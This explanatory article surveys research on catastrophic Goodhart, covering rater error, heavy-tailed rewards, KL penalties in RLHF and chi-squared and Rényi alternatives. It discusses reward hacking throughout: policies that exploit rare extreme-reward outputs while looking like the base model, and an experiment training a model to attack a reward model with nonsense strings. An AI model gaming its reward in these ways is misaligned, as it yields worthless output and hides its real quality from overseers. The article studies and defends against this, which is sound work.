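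This rater would score well on ordinary tests of accuracy. The example is contrived, since the possible overestimate grows with how bad the plan is, but one would expect the same pattern if harmful plans came with the most skilful persuasion.

### Dependence can also help

A commenter's gut instinct was to look at elliptical distributions, with densities like exp(−(ax² + bv²)^c). Their contours are ellipses, like those of two independent normal variables, but a small c gives them heavy tails. The error X and the value V are dependent unless c is 1. When c is below 1, a plan with an extreme error is also more likely to have an extreme value, whether positive or negative.

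With such a distribution, selecting for higher scores keeps raising the expected value however slowly the tails shrink, as long as the averages exist. Suppose x²/4 + v² is constant on each contour, so that errors are twice as spread out as values. The outcomes with a score of u lie on the line x + v = u. Along that line, x²/4 + v² is smallest at v = u/5 and rises equally on both sides, so the probabilities are symmetric around that point. The expected value is therefore u/5, as in the normal example with variances 1 and 4. Independent variables with equally heavy tails can produce catastrophic Goodhart, so tail heaviness alone doesn't determine the outcome.

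Kwa could imagine an elliptical distribution arising if every feature of a plan affected both quality and error in some random proportion, with heavy-tailed effect sizes. But Kwa found independence more natural, because a feature that makes people approve of a plan irrationally has probably been optimized for that and needn't have a huge effect on quality.

### When a more accurate rater does worse

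One of the authors suggested in the comments that, even without independence, catastrophic Goodhart might not happen if the error were light-tailed for plans of every quality and V were not too badly behaved. Kwa tested a version of this idea, that an unbiased rater with light-tailed errors always gives unlimited expected value, and found a counterexample.

Suppose a plan's true value V is standard normal. When V is between −1 and 1, the rater's error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4, and outside that range the rating is exactly right. This rater is at least as accurate as one whose error has variance 4 everywhere, but does much worse under selection. To score 100, a plan outside the range would need a true value of 100, which is far rarer than a plan inside the range getting an error of about 99. So nearly every plan that scores 100 or more has a true value between −1 and 1.

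The expected value tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa thought, because a plan at the top of the range needs a slightly smaller error than the others to pass the threshold. A normal tail is so steep far out that, at a threshold of 100, a plan with v = 1 is about 60 billion times as likely to pass as one with v = 0. The expected value is about 0.57 at a threshold of 10 and 0.96 at 100. If the error had variance 4 everywhere, those figures would be about 2.1 and 20.

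Kwa's conclusion still holds after the correction, because the gain is still limited. In the independent case, good plans reach very high scores because the rater overrates them as much as it overrates mediocre ones. Kwa called this kind of success fragile and said it came about "for the wrong reason." This fragility also weakens the advice to seek light-tailed errors, which guarantee unlimited gains only if they are also independent of a plan's true value. A comment under the appendix links to a prediction market on whether anyone will strengthen the results or prove something about the dependent case.

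### Is "catastrophic" the right word?

One reader liked the mathematics but objected to the word "catastrophic". In the theorem, selection ends with the same expected value as no selection, which the reader said "isn't very bad; it's where we started from!" The reader would keep the word for outcomes much worse than average, such as an AI that takes the world apart for materials. They worried that a company like OpenAI could read the result as proof that the worst case does no harm and proceed at full speed.

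The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting," the standard machine learning term for when a model loses its ability at one task after training on another. Such a model doesn't do much worse than random at the first task either. The authors had considered the unwanted connotation and couldn't think of a better name.

The reply also questioned how harmless the starting point is. Developers first train a language model to predict text and then try to align it, so if the alignment step adds no value, they still have an unaligned model, which is a bad outcome. For a superintelligent system, a random outcome might mean irreversibly putting the whole world into a random state. This is a fair point about powerful systems, but it assumes a much more dangerous starting point than the post's example, where a random string of 10,000 bits would almost certainly be gibberish that nobody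 could carry out.

Thomas and Kwa hadn't studied cases in which expected value falls without limit because, according to the reply, independence rules them out and other work had already formalized how pursuing one goal can damage another. For example, Skalse and colleagues showed in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) that under certain conditions, leaving anything out of a reward function makes it possible to raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the true one. Thomas and Kwa wanted to show that selection can fail even when the error has nothing to do with the goal. Extremal Goodhart is nevertheless more important overall, according to the same reply.

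## From the post to reinforcement learning: the 2024 paper and later work

According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, 408 people voted on LessWrong's best posts of 2023. Thomas and Kwa's post placed 62nd and Neyman's placed eighth. A reviewer credited *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* with "using actual math" but found its assumptions "too toyish for most applications".

The main negative result in Thomas and Kwa's next work does not rely on the much-criticized assumption of independence. They published the work as a forum post in May 2024. A paper version followed that December at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, with Adrià Garriga-Alonso of the research organisation FAR AI as third author.

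### Reward minus a penalty

The 2024 paper replaces conditioning with a setup closer to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots. In RLHF, people compare answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward is the proxy score U.

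Developers know that the reward model makes mistakes, so they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The training goal is then to maximize

E[U] − β · KL(P‖Q), where KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

Q(x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer x, P(x) is the new model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence, measured in nats, is the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is than the starting model to give an answer, averaged over the new model's answers. Keeping it small is meant to keep those answers similar to the starting model's, where the reward model's errors are hopefully small.

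Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope fails if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed. For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first.

### High reward at almost no cost

Suppose the starting model's answers earn a reward above t with probability t^(−3), for t ≥ 1. The average reward is 1.5. Suppose we then change the model so that 1% of its answers have rewards above 1,000, without changing the relative frequencies within that group or within the rest. Answers above 1,000 earn 1,500 on average, so the mean rises by about 15. Their total probability rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred, a factor of ten million. The KL divergence is 0.01 · ln(10⁷) + 0.99 · ln(0.99), or about 0.15 nats.

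Moving only 0.01% of the probability, but to rewards above 100,000, again raises the mean by about 15, with a smaller KL divergence of about 0.0024.

Giving a probability of c/t to rewards U above t raises the mean reward by at least about c, with a KL divergence of roughly (c/t) · ln(1/P(U > t)). If the reward has a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t increases. If the tail is exponential, the logarithm is proportional to t, so the KL divergence never falls below a fixed positive amount.

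If V is light-tailed, a small KL limits how far the average true value can move. For a standard normal V, the limit is √(2·KL), which is 0.55 in the first version of the example and 0.07 in the second. This limit holds however V and X are related, so this half of the argument doesn't need independence. In the second version, the reward rises by 15 and the true value by at most 0.07, and raising t further shrinks that limit towards zero. If V is heavy-tailed too, a small KL limits neither the reward nor the true value, and the average true value could rise or fall by any amount.

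A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so Kwa and colleagues also have to show that it can produce such a distribution of finished answers. It can do this by choosing each token with the probability that the new distribution gives it after the text so far. The KL divergences for the individual tokens add up to the KL divergence for the whole answer, so writing token by token doesn't increase the total. The argument requires the reward to depend only on the finished text, as it does in ordinary RLHF.

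The paper's encouraging result still relies on the error X and the true value V being independent. For a given β, the best policy (the rule by which the model picks its answers) multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), which equals e^(X/β) · e^(V/β). Because of independence, only the second factor changes the distribution of V, and the average of V rises without limit as β goes to zero. If value and error are normal with variances 1 and 4, as in the hiring test, the average value is 1/β and the average error is 4/β, so true value again makes up a fifth of the gain. "Light-tailed" must again mean thinner than exponential, because if rewards have the tail e^(−t), the penalized goal has no maximum when β is 1 or less.

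### Would training find such a policy?

Kwa and colleagues don't claim that it would. When developers subtract a fixed multiple of the KL, they think it more likely that reward and KL will both keep growing, so true value could grow too. Sampling is also a practical obstacle, because in the second version of the example the starting model produces the answers that matter only once in 10^15 attempts. A training run would never sample one unless it moved the model toward them gradually.

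Two variations worry them more. In one, developers cap the KL, or keep adjusting β to hold it near a target. The cap limits how much true value the model can gain, and the researchers expect that gain to end up near zero. In the example, using 0.0024 nats of KL on rare, enormous rewards adds 15 points, while using the same amount on better answers adds at most 0.07, so an optimizer with a fixed KL limit would give up quality to make its rare hacks bigger. In the other variation, developers put the *average* reward through a function with a ceiling. Near the ceiling there is little reward left to gain, so the easiest way to improve the objective is to bring the KL back towards zero, which also shrinks the gain in true value towards zero.

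Capping the reward for each answer prevents the problem, because no answer can then receive enough reward to justify the gamble. The cap has a drawback where real outcomes are heavy-tailed. A stock-trading system with clipped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

If a model ended up with such a policy, the policy would be hard to notice, because in the second version of the example the model behaves exactly like the starting model 9,999 times out of 10,000.

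### Are reward models heavy-tailed?

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one from OpenAssistant with 1.4 billion parameters and one called Starling with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant scores looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, because one plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail while another estimate was consistent with a light one. The chatbot's texts matter more here because RLHF doesn't start from a model that writes random tokens.

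Sampling can't settle the question, though, because the example above depends on events with a probability of one in a billion or less. So the authors also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and Llama would write it with a probability of about e^(−1340). A policy that used this text 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain just 0.019 in reward. (The paper prints 0.0257, which doesn't follow from its figures.) Keeping only the best one in about 630,000 of Llama's ordinary answers would have the same KL and gain far more reward.

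This is decent evidence that these two models didn't allow the gambles the theorem describes, but weaker evidence about reward models in general. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the authors expect that future sources of reward could well have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy tails are so common elsewhere.

### Why true performance falls anyway

The light tails are puzzling because optimizing against a reward model is known to go wrong. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model, in place of people, to label the training data for a proxy reward model. They then optimized the proxy and found that too much optimization lowered the gold score. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before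 the true objective began to fall. Reaching 10 nats by picking the best of many samples would take about 60,000 samples per answer.

Light-tailed, independent errors should not produce such a fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and true value are dependent. Answers that the reward model greatly overestimates may have features that people dislike. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models.

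The 10 nats fit the first explanation better. Catastrophic Goodhart in the KL setting can happen with hardly any movement away from the starting model, but these models had moved a long way before anything went wrong. So the best-known overoptimization experiments are probably not examples of catastrophic Goodhart.

Later theory confirms that the form of the dependence between error and true value matters a lot. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had found that selection can do unlimited harm if the tail of the error depends on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a case in which the error X tends to be large when the true value V is small. In one version, V is exponential with an average of 1, and for a given V, the chance that X exceeds x is e^(−V(x² − 1)) for x of at least 1. Across all options, the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², and the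 options where it does have an average value of 1/x² as well. At a threshold of 100, the selected options therefore have an average value of about 0.0001. If the error had the same tail but were independent of V, their average would be 1.

Strangely, a thinner error tail makes average value fall faster in this model. If the error's tail is 1/x³, average value also falls like 1/x³. This results from how Majka and El-Mhamdi link the error to the value, and I wouldn't expect it to hold in other cases.

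If value (V) and error (X) are instead jointly normal, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that correlation between them does not cause this problem, provided V varies more than X. That condition guarantees a positive correlation between score and value, so the straight-line formula for the normal case still applies. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi look for the source of the problem in causal structure, such as a hidden factor that affects both the measure and the goal.

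### A penalty that limits the damage

If KL penalizes rare, extreme changes too lightly, an obvious remedy is a stricter penalty. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio P(x)/Q(x), rather than its logarithm, and subtracts 1. In the first version of the example, 1% of answers became 10⁷ times more likely, so the chi-squared divergence is about 10⁵. In the second, 0.01% became 10¹¹ times more likely, so it is about 10⁷. The second version therefore has a chi-squared divergence a hundred times larger than the first, even though its KL divergence is smaller.

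Any change to the distribution can move the average of a quantity by at most its original standard deviation times √χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the original distribution. The rewards in the example have a standard deviation of 0.87, so raising their average by 15 requires a χ² of at least 300.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, turn this into a guarantee about true reward. They assume only that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation r over the situations and actions that the starting policy produces. Measure each reward in its own standard deviations, and split the proxy into r times the true reward plus a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), so its average can rise by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any further gain in the proxy has to come from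 the true reward:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

For example, if r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the proxy has gained 0.8 standard deviations, the true reward has gained at least 0.25. The result requires finite variances, but not independence or light tails. It doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the right-hand side may be negative for every policy that training can reach.

Laidlaw and colleagues also change the usual penalty so that it compares how often two policies reach each situation and take each action there, rather than the actions they take in the same situation. In a simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in actions, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two comparisons are equivalent.

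They tested the penalties in five environments with flawed rewards. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and cars trained without a penalty blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could flow freely. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs, at the best strength found for each penalty.

| Environment | Starting policy | No penalty | KL, actions only | KL, situations and actions | Chi-squared, situations and actions |
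|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same | 16.94 |

All the penalties avoid the disastrous results of training without one. For glucose, nearly all of the further improvement comes from comparing situations, and switching from KL to chi-squared adds little. In RLHF, the case closest to Kwa's theorem, chi-squared beats KL by 0.13, which is less than the spread of 0.27 between KL runs. Chi-squared makes a large difference only in the tomato gridworld. None of these environments was built to have heavy-tailed errors, so the experiments don't really test the case where chi-squared should help most according to the theory.

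In a comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Kwa called the paper great and summarized its result as chi-squared working where KL doesn't. But Kwa thought chi-squared would probably be useful only if the starting policy is already capable, because the new policy can't become exponentially more likely to reach any state. Suppose a model writes a correct proof once in a billion attempts, and training raises that to half of attempts. The KL is about 9.7 nats, which is ordinary for RLHF, but the chi-squared divergence is about 250 million. A chi-squared penalty strict enough to rule out the gambles would therefore prevent this improvement too.

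### Work from 2026

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, also assume a correlation of r, but train the policy against the worst true reward consistent with it. An exact formula for that worst case gives a guaranteed true gain of 0.28 rather than 0.25 in the example with r = 0.8, because the part of the divergence used to raise the proxy can't also be used to lower the true reward.

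Liu and colleagues' more useful contribution may be practical. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by looking at the true reward, which nobody can do in a real application. Their method also uses a neural network to estimate how far the policy has moved. Liu and colleagues found that this network had too little training, so policies still reached situations the starting policy never visits. Training it for longer reduced this. The new method did better than the old one on worst-case reward, as expected, since that is what it optimizes. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, its reward was also higher on average and varied less across a wide range of randomly drawn true rewards.

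The most direct follow-up to the KL theorem is *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026). They use Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order, where order 1 is KL and order 2 is ln(1 + χ²). They prove that for any order above 1, limiting the divergence also limits the expected reward if the reward's tail is no heavier than e^(−x^θ) for some positive θ. This covers many heavy tails, but not power laws like the one in the example. The result limits only the proxy reward, so it doesn't by itself guarantee any true value.

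Zhang and colleagues agree that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made the tails heavy themselves. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on a small reward model's scores, after raising the absolute value of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. This stretches the tails without changing which of two answers scores higher. They evaluated the results with a stronger reward model not used in training. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's ratings rose and then collapsed while the training reward kept climbing. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the ratings generally rose and levelled off.

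This is the nearest thing to an experimental test of whether heavy tails make KL fail, and the result is consistent with what the theorem suggests. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because all the runs used the same β. A Rényi divergence never decreases as its order increases, so the higher orders also meant a stronger penalty, which could explain some of the stability.

In a second experiment, they left the scores unchanged and trained a model to attack a reward model with 8 billion parameters, using strings of tokens that didn't have to make sense. With a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail, and the ratings from a separate reward model rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, the tail was thinner and the ratings levelled off. These tails come from the model after it was trained to attack, whereas the KL theorem concerns the rewards of the starting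 model. Still, a reward model that looks light-tailed on ordinary text can evidently give extreme scores to text optimized for them.
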